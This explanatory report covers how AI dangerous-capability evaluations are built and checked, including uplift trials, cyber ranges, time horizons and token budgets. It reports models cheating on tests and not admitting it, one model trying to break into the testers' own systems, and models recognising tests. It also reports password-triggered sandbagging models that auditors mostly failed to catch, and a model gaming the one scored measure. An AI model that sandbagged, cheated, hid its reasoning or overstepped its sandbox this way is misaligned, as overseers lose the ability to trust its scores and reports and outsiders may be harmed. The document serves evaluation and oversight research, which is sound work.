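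Uplift can rise without a new model if people learn to use an existing one better or a company builds a simpler interface around it. The laboratory evidence on this is mixed. The heaviest AI users in Active Site's trial were not clearly more successful at growing cells than the lightest users, so practice in prompting may matter less in the laboratory than knowing what to ask and what to do with the answer.

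### Novices or experts

Most of these trials recruited novices, and some biosecurity researchers think that testing novices gives warning too late. Experts can ask precise questions, spot wrong answers and act on good ones, so they should benefit from a new model well before novices do. AI may have been giving trained people dangerous help for years by the time an untrained person can use it to finish Active Site's tasks.

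Past attacks give this argument some support. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had members with graduate degrees in biology and chemistry, and the anthrax letters of 2001 were probably the work of a senior biodefence researcher. According to Mouton and colleagues, the cult's attempt to use botulinum toxin failed because its members did not understand the bacterium. An AI model may be most helpful to people like these, who have training but are stuck on a particular problem.

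The case for testing novices is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose one person in a million would try to kill huge numbers of people if they could. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but only 0.2 among 200,000 people with biology PhDs. Under these assumptions, experts would pose as much danger as everyone else only if each of their attempts were 1,500 times as likely to succeed.

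That may well be true today, since a novice's chance of making a working biological weapon is close to zero. The calculation also assumes that experts are no more likely than anyone else to want to attack, but access to dangerous material might itself give someone the idea. Still, it shows why even a small increase in novices' abilities would matter. If AI ever gave them a realistic chance, far more people could cause a catastrophe.

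Early warning trials make more sense if they start with people who have some training, such as biology graduate students, because uplift would probably appear in them sooner than in novices. Novice trials can then show how far the danger has spread. So far nobody seems to have published a laboratory uplift trial with experts. Active Site found no clear sign that prior experience changed how much AI helped participants grow cells, but they were all close to being beginners, so its data can't settle whether uplift appears sooner in trained people.

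Experts are harder to compare with each other than novices are, because a new PhD and a professor with 20 years' experience may differ more than any two groups in the trial. A crossover design largely avoids this problem. Each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, and researchers compare that person's two results. Half the experts start with AI. Scale AI and SecureBio used a similar design, in which ten novices alternated between working with and without AI. However, people remember what the model taught them, which can improve their later work without it and make the uplift look smaller.

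### Persuasion

Outside biology, a June 2026 study from UK AISI and the University of Oxford compared AI directly with highly skilled people. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg et al.) found that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

In this study the AI replaced the human expert instead of helping a novice, so it was not an uplift trial in the usual sense. That difference matters less for persuasion, because someone who wants to persuade people can let the model talk to them, whereas a novice who wants a virus still has to make it after reading the model's advice. Researchers can also measure the real outcome of persuasion safely, by counting donations, so they don't have to guess how well a proxy task predicts it.

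## Building and running an agent assessment

In the persuasion study, the AI worked by itself. Agent assessments test whether a model could carry out other tasks on its own, such as attacking a network, copying itself to another computer or building a biological AI tool. Evaluators don't have to recruit or train participants, so the test can take hours or days instead of months.

### The parts of an assessment

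A model only produces text, and the scaffold (the software around it) turns the text into actions. In a common design, the model writes a command, the scaffold runs it and returns the output, and the model reads the output before choosing its next step. This loop continues until the model submits an answer or runs out of budget. On long tasks, the scaffold may also condense the record of earlier steps so that it still fits in the model's input.

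The tools are what the scaffold lets the model use, such as a command line or a web browser. The environment is the set of computers the model works on, which evaluators try to seal off from real systems. The task consists of a goal and any files the model needs. The budget limits the time, steps or tokens (short pieces of text that a model reads and writes) that the model can use. A scorer, usually another program, decides whether the model succeeded.

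Changing one of these parts can change the result completely. In *ReproBAIT*, Muthupandiyan, Dur and colleagues (2026) asked agents to rebuild a published biology tool and compared the copies with the original. With a simple scaffold, the open-weight model Kimi K3 built a copy that scored 71.9% as well as the original. With a more elaborate scaffold, it scored zero, probably because it had trouble calling the tools. The same kind of change moved the scores of two other models by at most 1.6 percentage points. Each result comes from one attempt or an average of two, so the exact figures are uncertain. Still, evaluators who had tried only the elaborate scaffold might have concluded that Kimi K3 couldn't rebuild the tool.

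Evaluators also need a human baseline, which shows how well people do the same task or how long they take. UK AISI notes that the baseline depends on how much expertise the people have, whether they can use the internet and whether they have a reason to try hard. Timing experts is slow and expensive. *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that AISI timed people on just over a third of its short cyber tasks and relied on experts' estimates for the rest.

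### A capture-the-flag task from prompt to score

In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to find a "flag", usually a short string of characters, that the evaluators have hidden on a computer system. UK AISI uses this format extensively because it works for many skills and levels of difficulty, and because a program can check the answer.

Suppose evaluators want to test whether an agent could move through a hospital's network for the criminal gang that can't do so itself. They build three simulated machines and put a flag in a file on the third. In the prompt, they tell the agent that it has an ordinary account on the first machine, may touch only these three machines and can use up to 10 million tokens. They also describe what a flag looks like.

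The agent looks around the first machine and picks a way to reach the second. Its attempt fails, so it reads the error message and tries something else, which works. After several more failures, it opens the file on the third machine and submits the flag, having used 4 million tokens. The scorer checks that the submission matches the correct string and records a pass. If the agent had reached the third machine but not opened the file, it would have failed, unless the evaluators had hidden smaller flags along the way.

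The evaluators then reset the machines and run the task again, because a model makes different choices each time. If the agent succeeds in three out of ten runs, its success rate is 30%. Many reports instead give Pass@k, which AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* defines as the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts. An agent with a 30% chance on each independent attempt has a 97% chance of at least one success in ten (1 − 0.7¹⁰). Pass@10 is therefore more useful for assessing what an attacker could do if they can keep trying without getting caught, while the success rate is more useful if they get only one chance.

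Neither figure shows how the agent got the flag, so someone has to read the transcripts, the full records of what the agent did, to find out whether a broken tool caused a failure or the agent passed by cheating.

Models have improved quickly at these tasks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that no model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time.

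### From short tasks to whole attacks

Evaluators use the same basic set-up for much longer tasks and for other subjects. The table compares five kinds of task.

| Task | What the agent does | How evaluators score it | What a high score leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short cyber tasks | Finds a flag, using a few skills | Exact match with the flag | Whether the agent can combine its skills in a long attack |
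| Cyber ranges | Attacks a simulated network from start to finish | Steps completed, and whether it finished | Whether it would succeed against defenders |
| Self-replication subtasks | Does one part of copying itself to a new computer | Whether it completed that part | Whether it could do every part in a row on real systems |
| AI research tasks | Reproduces a published result or improves a model | Comparison with a known result | Whether it could do new research |
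| Biological computing tasks | Builds or uses software for biology | Quality of the output on unseen data | Whether the output would work in a laboratory |

A real attack can involve dozens of steps on many machines, so an agent that passes every short task might still fail partway through. To test for this, UK AISI built "The Last Ones", a cyber range that simulates a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates it would take a human about 20 hours.

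In April 2026, AISI gave Claude Mythos Preview ten attempts with up to 100 million tokens each. It was the first model to finish the attack, succeeding in three attempts, and it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6 was next, with an average of 16 steps. In May, AISI reported that a version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic had saved later in its development had finished the attack in six of ten attempts.

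It would be easy to read this as a doubling in a month, but ten runs are too few to show that. The Wilson interval is a standard way to calculate the range of true success rates that fit a small sample. If *p* is the observed rate, *n* the number of runs and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

Three successes in ten runs give an interval from about 11% to 60%, and six in ten give one from 31% to 83%. The intervals overlap between 31% and 60%, so both checkpoints could have the same true rate, though the overlap doesn't prove that they do. A direct comparison is also inconclusive. If the checkpoints were equally good, the newer one would get at least six of the nine successes about 18% of the time by chance.

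AISI would need about 40 runs of each checkpoint to reliably tell a 30% success rate from a 60% one, according to the same formula used to calculate the size of an uplift trial. The institute has released a tool that helps reduce the cost by stopping tests once their results are precise enough and continuing those whose results are still uncertain.

Better evidence of improvement comes from AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an attack on industrial control systems. The April checkpoint never finished it, while the newer one finished it in three of ten attempts. The April checkpoint got stuck on ordinary office computers before it reached the industrial equipment, so AISI warned against concluding that it was bad at attacking such equipment. When an agent fails a long task, evaluators should look at where it stopped before deciding which ability it lacks.

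Small samples also make it hard to compare different companies' models. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) discusses sceptics who pointed out that GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. But a test can't show which of two models is better if both get nearly everything right. On "The Last Ones", GPT-5.5 finished three of ten attempts, the same as the April checkpoint of Mythos Preview and half as many as the newer checkpoint.

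Both ranges are easier to attack than many real networks. They have no active defenders and lack security tools that real companies often use. The agent also starts with access to the network and isn't penalised for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks once inside, but couldn't say whether it would succeed against a well-defended one. This is still worrying in the case of the hospital gang, because its members can already get into networks and many small organisations have weak defences. The result is much weaker evidence of a threat to a bank with a round-the-clock security team. AISI said it was developing ranges with active defenders, which should also separate the best models more clearly.

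A result like this on a closed model also gives some warning of what open-weight models, which attackers can download, will soon be able to do. In 2026, UK AISI found that leading open-weight models did about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025, so defenders are getting less time to prepare.

### Self-replication and AI research

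A model that could copy itself to other computers without human help would be difficult to shut down. Letting an agent try the whole process on real systems would be reckless, so evaluators test simplified parts of it, such as obtaining computing power. In December 2025, UK AISI reported that success rates on its self-replication tests had risen from under 5% to over 60% in two years. It added that models were unlikely to succeed under real-world conditions.

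That caveat is reasonable, because an agent has to succeed at every step. If self-replication took five steps and the agent managed each one 60% of the time, it would complete all five in about 8% of attempts (0.6⁵). Real computing companies might demand payment and proof of identity, and could delete a copy they found. However, 8% would be alarming for an agent that could try hundreds of times. The figures also date from 2025, before the jump in cyber ability that AISI saw in Mythos Preview.

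Evaluators test models on AI research because a model good at it could speed up the development of even more capable models. These tests build on ordinary programming. By late 2025 the best models succeeded more than 40% of the time on software tasks that take a person an hour, up from less than 5% two years earlier.

Harder tests ask the agent to reproduce a published piece of research. In Inspect Evals' *PaperBench*, the agent gets a read-only folder containing a paper and another folder for its own work. Reproducing a paper demands programming skill and persistence, but somebody has already chosen the question and found that the method works. A high score is therefore only partial evidence that a model is close to OpenAI's "superhuman research-scientist agent", which would have to choose good questions and recognise when an idea is failing.

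### Rebuilding biological tools from a paper

On 26 October 2026, UK AISI and SecureBio published the test in which Kimi K3 did badly with one of the scaffolds. Some developers of specialised AI tools that can design proteins and other molecules keep their code private, to make money or to limit misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) points out that keeping the code private offers much less protection if an agent can rebuild the tool from its published description.

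The researchers chose three tools. ProteinMPNN finds a sequence of building blocks that should fold into a given protein shape. RFdiffusion3 generates new protein structures, and the researchers tested only its simplest function. The third is a molecular design tool whose code is private and whose name they withheld.

Each agent received the training data, 12 hours on one graphics processor, and either the paper's summary or the full paper, but no internet access. A separate machine held the test data and scored the finished tool, so the agent couldn't look up the answers. Each score is a percentage of the original tool's result on one measure, so 100% means the copy did equally well. The table gives the average of three attempts with the full paper.

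| Model | Molecular design tool | ProteinMPNN | RFdiffusion3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100.7% | 109.5% | 22.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.5% | 90.5% | 99.6%, by looking up known structures |
| Kimi K3 | 99.2% | 92.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3.8-2.4T | 99.9% | 76.7% | 18.2% |

All four agents matched the private tool, but the measure was easy. It counts how many of a tool's suggestions are chemically valid molecules, which doesn't show whether any would be useful. Muthupandiyan and colleagues think Claude Opus 5 got its scores above 100% for ProteinMPNN by concentrating on the one measure that was scored, so those scores do not mean that it invented a better tool.

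No agent clearly rebuilt RFdiffusion3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost 100% by returning known protein structures, but the task was to train a model that generates new ones. Claude Opus 5's best attempt reached 60%, but at least 99 of its 100 structures contained no beta sheet, a flat arrangement that appeared in 98 of RFdiffusion3's 100. The main measure alone would not have revealed either problem.

The time limit may also explain some of the failures. When the researchers ran RFdiffusion3's published training code for 12 hours on the same hardware, it scored zero, while ProteinMPNN's code reached 89%. Without this check, readers might have blamed the agents for failing at a task that was perhaps impossible in 12 hours.

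The models may also have seen the published tools during training. An automated check found signs that agents had recalled details in 17 of the 24 attempts at ProteinMPNN, but in only 3 of the 24 attempts at the private tool. It also found that some of the agents' code exactly matched the original ProteinMPNN code. The agents may therefore do worse on a tool that is new to them.

An attempt cost about $13 to $31 on average, so someone could try many times and keep the best result. But the agents received ready-to-use training data, which a person copying a secret tool might have to collect first. The test therefore shows that keeping code private is weak protection when the data are available, but it doesn't show how far an agent would get without the data. Muthupandiyan and colleagues suggest further research on data controls.

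### Time horizons

Because assessments cover so many kinds of task, evaluators want one figure they can track across models. A time horizon is the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, where length means the time a skilled person would take. A model with a 50% time horizon of two hours succeeds about half the time at tasks that take a skilled person two hours, even if the model finishes them in ten minutes.

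To calculate it, evaluators run a model on many tasks of different lengths and fit a curve to the results. METR, which made the measure widely known, assumes that the probability of success is a logistic function of the logarithm of human task time. This gives an S-shaped curve that starts near 100% for very short tasks and falls towards zero for very long ones:

*P* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*b*(ln *h* − ln *t*))) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

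Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50% time horizon and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, *P* is one half.

In late 2025, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. METR has since revised its estimates, but these figures show how the formula works. At 27 minutes *P* is 0.8, so (27/289)^*b* must equal 0.25, and *b* is about 0.585. For a two-hour task,

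*P* = 1 / (1 + (120/289)^0.585) ≈ 1 / 1.598 ≈ 63%

The same curve gives a 43% chance of success on an eight-hour task and 33% on a 16-hour one. The two horizons are so far apart because success falls slowly as tasks get longer. Someone who needs reliable work would care about the 27-minute horizon, but an attacker who can tolerate failure would care more about the 289-minute one, or about even longer tasks with a lower chance of success.

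UK AISI uses the 80% horizon for cyber tasks. In November 2025 it estimated that this horizon was doubling every eight months. In February 2026 it revised the estimate to every 4.7 months since late 2024. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview then exceeded both trends. AISI calculated from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks was doubling every 4.2 months, a similar rate on a separate set of tasks.

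But the best models are becoming too capable for current tests to measure reliably. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), METR estimated the time horizon of an early version of Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. A reliable estimate requires tasks that the model often fails. If a model completes nearly all the longest tasks, the results would look much the same whether its true horizon was 20 hours or 200.

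AISI has the same problem. The longest task in its short suite takes a person 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six every time. GPT-5.5 always completed five, and completed the sixth after AISI removed the token limit. Few people have done these six tasks either, so their human times are uncertain. Harder tasks would help, but writing a 40-hour task and paying several experts to attempt it could easily take longer than the wait for the next model.

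### How the budget changes the score and the trend

UK AISI measures its trend with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per task, which keeps results comparable across years but restricts newer models' performance. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reports that success rates kept rising when AISI and the security company Irregular gave models much larger token budgets. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

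The success rate rose by roughly the same number of percentage points each time AISI doubled the token budget. AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million. That is a little over five points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If a company had set its threshold at 20%, the model would fall below it at the smaller budget but might exceed it at the larger one.

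A larger token budget helps most on long tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* found that an agent needed roughly 1.6 to 2 times as many tokens for a task that took a person twice as long. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. No model finished "The Last Ones" with fewer than 30 million tokens, so every attempt would have failed at the usual limit of 2.5 million.

Newer models also make better use of a large token budget, so the budget limit changes the apparent trend. For frontier models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lifted the 80% time horizon from about two hours to about 14. For models from the previous year, the growth trend was about 60% steeper with the larger budget. If the horizon doubled every 4.7 months with the smaller budget, it would double about every 2.9 months with the larger one. A government that planned its defences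 around the slower figure could fall well behind.

Without any limit on the budget, models do so well on AISI's short tasks that it can't calculate their time horizons. It makes sense to use a fixed, low budget to follow the trend and a much larger one when a company has to decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. AISI recommends publishing the whole curve of scores against budgets. If the curve is still rising when the test stops, readers know that the score is a lower bound.

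A single run is affordable even with a large token budget. At 50 million tokens, AISI paid about $10 per run on average and never more than $60, but the total grows with hundreds of tasks and several runs of each. Irregular suggests calculating the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high with a very small budget because almost no attempts succeed. It falls as the budget grows, then rises again once the extra money goes mostly to attempts that have no real chance of succeeding. The budget with the lowest cost per success is a sensible choice for evaluators, and the cost at that point is a rough estimate of what a criminal would pay for an attack.

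### Tasks that a program can score

More tokens don't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical questions, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra compute helps most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing whether an attack succeeded.

Evaluators also prefer tasks like these because a program can score them. A flag is either right or wrong, while an expert could need days to judge an original research plan. Agent assessments therefore concentrate on the work at which agents are probably strongest. A long time horizon on software tasks doesn't mean that a model could run a laboratory or a criminal organisation for the same number of hours.

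The bias is smaller for cyber-attacks, because a real attacker can also see at once whether an attempt has worked. It is probably much larger for biology, where an agent may wait weeks for an experiment to finish and may not be able to tell why it failed. A high score on a biological computing task is a good reason to test the model in a laboratory, but it can't replace that test.

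## Checking whether a score is too low or too high

An agent that fetches the file from the simulated hospital network in 60 of 200 runs has a success rate of 30%. Evaluators have to check whether that figure reflects what the agent can do before they compare it with a threshold. The figure is too low if the agent refused some runs or had a broken tool, and too high if it cheated or the scorer accepted wrong answers. These errors can partly cancel out, so a plausible score needs checking as much as a surprising one.

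### Weak elicitation

Elicitation is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability. They can write better prompts, add tools, pick the best of several answers, or have copies of the model criticise each other's work. UK AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* (July 2025) cites research suggesting that such methods can improve performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more computing power in training would. A test with little elicitation or a small token budget could therefore badly understate what a determined attacker would get from the model.

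Early advice on elicitation was tentative. METR (2024) recommended giving a model at least some training in using tools, a command line and a way to manage long tasks, but called its recommendations "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses only".

Under UK AISI's protocol, researchers run elicitation as an experiment. They first measure a baseline, such as the agent's score with a standard scaffold, and decide how they will analyse the results. They then run a small pilot, which in the hospital example might show that the agent forgets which machines it has already searched. They fix obvious failures like this, try other prompts and tools, and compare the improved agent with the baseline. They also report changes that didn't help, which saves colleagues from repeating them.

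The right amount of elicitation depends on the attacker in the risk model, since a small gang can't afford everything a government could. In 2024 AISI said it still had a long way to go before it could claim to get close to what a well-motivated attacker could achieve.

### Refusals and broken tools

A model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that can't do it. In 2025 AISI reviewed 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had made ten attempts at 71 cyber tasks. About 30% of one model's transcripts were around 800 messages long, and 95% of the model's messages in them were some version of "I'm sorry, but I can't comply with that". It usually sent these refusals through the tool for submitting answers, which it used 60,000 times in 710 attempts. AISI concluded that it couldn't tell whether the model could solve the tasks it had refused.

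Other models gave up less openly. After a first try, they declared the task impossible, asked for help or told the user what to do, and then stopped using their tools. AISI calls this a soft refusal. It is easy to mistake for inability, because a model that can't do the task may behave the same way.

Evaluators can correct for refusals by counting only the tasks the model attempted. If it solves 35 tasks out of 100 and refuses 30, its score becomes 35 out of 70, or 50%. But the refused tasks may have been harder than the rest, so it is better to rerun them on a version of the model that doesn't refuse.

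Broken tools and wrong settings are harder to notice because the model keeps working. In the same review, three models used a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and the scaffold used part of their budget on prompts to continue. Two others hardly used their reasoning mode, although AISI had set it to high. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026), a group of government testing bodies, treats debugging as a separate part of running an evaluation in its guidance. Evaluators can catch many faults by first solving the task themselves with the same tools the agent will have.

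### Sandbagging and test recognition

A model is sandbagging if it performs below its ability in a test, on purpose or because someone trained it to. A dishonest developer could train a model to fail tests for dangerous abilities and then release it with fewer safeguards. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) adds that a developer could cause sandbagging by accident, for example by trying to remove dangerous knowledge from a model but only hiding it.

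A model that recognises a test could sandbag, or deliberately do worse on it. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that an agent in a sealed-off environment had identified the institute by name, worked out who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. Recognising a test doesn't mean a model is sandbagging, though. When UK AISI searched data from its past tests, it found some cases of test recognition and soft refusals but no evidence of sandbagging.

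That search looked for overt signs, however, and a sandbagging model may not show any. Taylor and colleagues ran an auditing game to see whether evaluators could catch such models. One team prepared five models, and a second team, the auditors, had to work out which were sandbagging and on which tests. Two models were sandbagging, Cedar on many tests and Oak only on capture-the-flag tasks. The first team had trained both to answer like a weaker model unless the input contained a kind of password, which let the researchers confirm that the hidden ability was still there.

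The other three models were harmless. The first team had given two of them odd behaviors, such as switching languages, to make them look suspicious. The third was a weak model padded to look like a larger one.

The auditors first had 160 person-hours to study the models' answers and internal activity, and they classified one of the five models correctly. They suspected all three harmless models and said they were confident that only Cedar should be deployed. With another 80 hours, in which they could also train the models, they got two right. Flipping a coin for each model would get 2.5 right on average.

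The researchers tried ten methods in all, three of them (marked with an asterisk) only after the game, when they knew the answers.

| Method | Access needed | What the testers do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcript analysis | Answers | Look for suspicious mistakes | Cedar looked like an ordinary weak model, and harmless models looked suspicious |
| Prompting | Answers | Try many prompts and look for jumps in the score | Some harmless models improved more than Cedar |
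| User personas | Answers | Have the model write the user's side of a conversation, in case it gives itself away | Sandbaggers gave away no more than harmless models |
| Deception probes | Internal activity | Train a small classifier to recognise signs of dishonesty | Pointed to Cedar, but the odd habits caused false alarms |
| Sandbagging probes* | Internal activity | Train the classifier on examples of sandbagging instead | About as useful as deception probes |
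| Fuzzing* | Weights | Add random noise and see whether the model improves | Slightly larger gains where models sandbagged, but unreliable |
| Sparse autoencoders* | Internal activity | Break the activity into features that people can interpret | Some suspicious features, of uncertain value |
| Training on the same test | Training | Train the model on one correct solution | Restored the hidden ability every time, but some harmless models improved too |
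| Training on another test | Training | Train on one test and see whether scores on others rise | Worked on Cedar but not on Oak |
| Training against refusals | Training | Train the model to comply with harmful requests | No improvement |

Removing sandbagging was easier than detecting it. If evaluators only want the right score, they can train every model on a correct solution before the test, without knowing which ones are sandbagging. But the training can also push a score too high. It raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points, while the password raised it by only 13. In noughts and crosses, the training taught most of the models to win nearly every time, because their opponent always played the same way and they could copy the moves in the example.

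UK AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection* points out that the method also requires a correct solution, which may not exist for open-ended research, and permission to train the model, which outside testers often don't have. A model that decides for itself to sandbag might resist training better than one with a password. An experiment with one team of auditors and so few models can't show how often a method would work.

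### Leaked answers

A test written after a model's release can still leak, because an agent can find the answers during the test, on the internet or in a file the evaluators left behind. CAISI, as the US testing centre was then called, once discovered that agents had found a flag in a configuration file.

In 2025 the centre searched its old transcripts for successes that came from finding the answer or from exploiting a gap in the scoring. Hamin and Edelman report such successes in at least 0.3% of runs on one set of cyber tasks, about 0.3% on a set of programming tasks and 4.8% on another cyber set. These averages can understate the error for particular models. On the programming tasks, all five successes from exploiting the scoring came from o4-mini and raised its score by about one percentage point (5 out of 498 tasks).

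### Lenient graders and practice on the test

When a task has no single right answer, evaluators often have another AI model grade the replies using a rubric. AISI checks its automatic graders against scores from human experts, because a lenient grader can greatly inflate a low score. If *p* is the true success rate, *s* the share of correct answers that the grader accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts, the measured rate is

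*m* = *ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*

With a true rate of 20%, a grader that accepts 95% of correct answers and 15% of wrong ones would report 31% (0.2 × 0.95 + 0.8 × 0.15). A model that never succeeded would still score 15%. If experts regrade a sample of the answers, evaluators can estimate *s* and *f* and calculate the true rate:

*p* = (*m* − *f*) / (*s* − *f*) = (0.31 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 20%

Evaluators can also inflate a score by tuning their prompts on the same tasks they use for the final test. If they try 20 equally good prompts, each with a true success rate of 30%, and run each one 50 times, the best will score about 42% on average through luck alone. Publishing that score would overstate the agent's ability by about 12 points. The same prompt would probably score around 30% on new tasks.

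### Cheating

UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (July 2026) defines cheating as acting outside a task's scope or against its rules to reach the goal by a shortcut. The term doesn't necessarily imply intent to deceive. The institute ran each of five models 475 times on cyber tasks, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it*. All five tried to cheat without being prompted to.

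The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol, 11.4% for GPT-5.5, 9.1% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 7.8% for Claude Mythos Preview. With 475 runs per model, the difference between the highest and lowest rates is probably real, but the differences between neighbouring models could easily be due to chance. More capable models didn't cheat more often, so UK AISI thinks training methods matter a great deal.

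These figures count all attempts to cheat, including failed ones, so they don't show how much cheating would have raised the scores. They are also lower bounds, because UK AISI searched the transcripts with another AI model, which may have missed some cases even though UK AISI tested it on known examples.

Asking the models whether they had cheated was not a reliable check, because they didn't consistently admit it. They described what they had done as wrong less than half the time, perhaps in some cases because they had misunderstood the rules. Their written reasoning often didn't reveal the cheating either. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote no reasoning in 87% of cheating cases, according to The Decoder, and GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning showed no sign of cheating in 40%.

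UK AISI says that it manually reviews transcripts for all its published capability results and that, to the best of its knowledge, cheating has not inflated any of them. This is reassuring, but reviewers would mistake sufficiently well-hidden cheating for genuine success.

A broken test can also lead a model to cheat. UK AISI accidentally made one task impossible, and the model kept looking for a workaround until it tried to get into the institute's own systems.

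### Three scores for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR (2026) found in June that it couldn't reliably measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, because the model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of scaffold. The test used more than 100 programming tasks that take people a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR calculated the 50% time horizon in three ways.

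| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval | What the rule assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours | The model couldn't have solved those tasks honestly |
| By dropping those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours | The remaining runs are representative |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond what the tasks can reliably measure | The model could have solved all of those tasks honestly |

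Under METR's usual rule, the statistical error range is 5 to 40 hours. Changing the rule raises the estimate to 71 hours or to more than 270, both far above that range. The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, which is about a year and a half of progress if time horizons double every four months. Running the same tasks more often would narrow the statistical range but wouldn't show which rule is right.

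Dropping the cheating runs left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a strong model. As a result, the interval under this rule is so wide that it includes 270 hours and extends almost down to 11.3 hours.

METR didn't consider any of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model was not far ahead of the best existing ones and had not reached OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI research. It based this on other test scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and on the long-term trend. The conclusion is plausible, but a trend is weak evidence for early warning, because evaluators most need to catch a model that breaks the trend.

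Repairing the tasks and rerunning them would avoid having to choose between rules. Hamin and Edelman recommend closing loopholes and stating clearly in the prompt what is allowed. METR also thinks the wording of its prompts may affect how often models cheat. But repairs take time, and UK AISI warns that pressure to work quickly can make such checks hard to complete.

### Reading the transcripts

Evaluators find most of these problems by reading transcripts, but they can rarely read them all. AISI, for example, had 6,390, many of them longer than 10,000 words. If there are few enough successes, it makes sense to read all of them, because a warning may depend on them. A random sample of the failures from each model and difficulty level is also worth reading.

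A program can then search the rest for problems that the readers found. AISI began by reading a selection of failed runs, then counted messages and tool calls, searched for phrases and had another AI model label part of the transcripts. NIST describes a loop in which evaluators design such a scanner, check its results and improve it. They still need to read a random sample of the transcripts that the scanner cleared. If they find no cheating in 100 of them, up to 3% of all the cleared transcripts could still contain some, by the rule of three.

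Reviewers sort the failures into three groups: the agent could not do the task, it would not do it, or the test was broken. In the hospital example, suppose the reviewers have time to read all 200 transcripts.

| What the reviewers found | Runs | What to do with the score |
|---|---|---|
| Honest success | 50 | Count as success |
| Success by cheating | 6 | Close the loophole and run again |
| Wrong answer that the grader accepted | 4 | Count as failure |
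| Could not | 90 | Count as failure |
| Would not | 30 | Run again on a version that doesn't refuse |
| Test was broken | 20 | Repair and run again |

The original score was 30%, from 60 apparent successes out of 200. The reviewers confirmed only 50 and decided to repeat 56 runs. The score would have fallen to 25% if all 56 had failed and risen to 53% if all had succeeded. When the reviewers repeated them, 24 succeeded, which gave a corrected score of 37% (74 out of 200).

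The review would probably miss a model like Cedar, whose failures looked like those of a weaker model. Reviewers would put those failures under "could not", so even the 53% might be too low.

### What evaluators can claim before the checks are finished

Evaluators often have to report before they can repeat any runs. Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, argue that regulation should require developers to state and justify the assumptions behind their tests, including that elicitation was adequate. They think many of these can't currently be justified well. A report written before any runs are repeated should at least name the assumptions that nobody has tested.

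As in red teaming, one success that reviewers have confirmed was achieved without cheating shows that the model can do the task, even if elicitation was weak and nobody looked for sandbagging. A low score shows only how often this version succeeded with this scaffold, budget and amount of elicitation, not that the model can't do the task. A high score that nobody has checked for cheating is a reason to read the transcripts before claiming that the model has the ability.

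Before repeating any runs, the evaluators in the hospital example could report that the agent succeeded honestly in at least 25% of its attempts. If their threshold was 15%, the agent has crossed it, and the remaining checks can't change that. If it was 40%, they should report the result as undecided, because repeating the runs could still put the score anywhere from 25% to 53%.

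## Keeping a dangerous-capability test from causing harm

The test conditions that best reveal an agent's abilities also let it harm people outside the test. To find out what a capable attacker could do with a model, evaluators give it strong tools, a large budget and sometimes open internet access, and they switch off the filters that would block an attack. They may miss a dangerous ability if they restrict the agent in any of these ways, but with no restrictions, an agent that is trying to break into computers can reach other people's machines over the internet.

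Suppose the agent in the hospital example gets stuck on the second machine, and the evaluators have let it go online to download tools. It might try to get in through the company that supplies the hospital's software. The simulated hospital has no supplier, but the agent could find a real company with a similar name and attack it.

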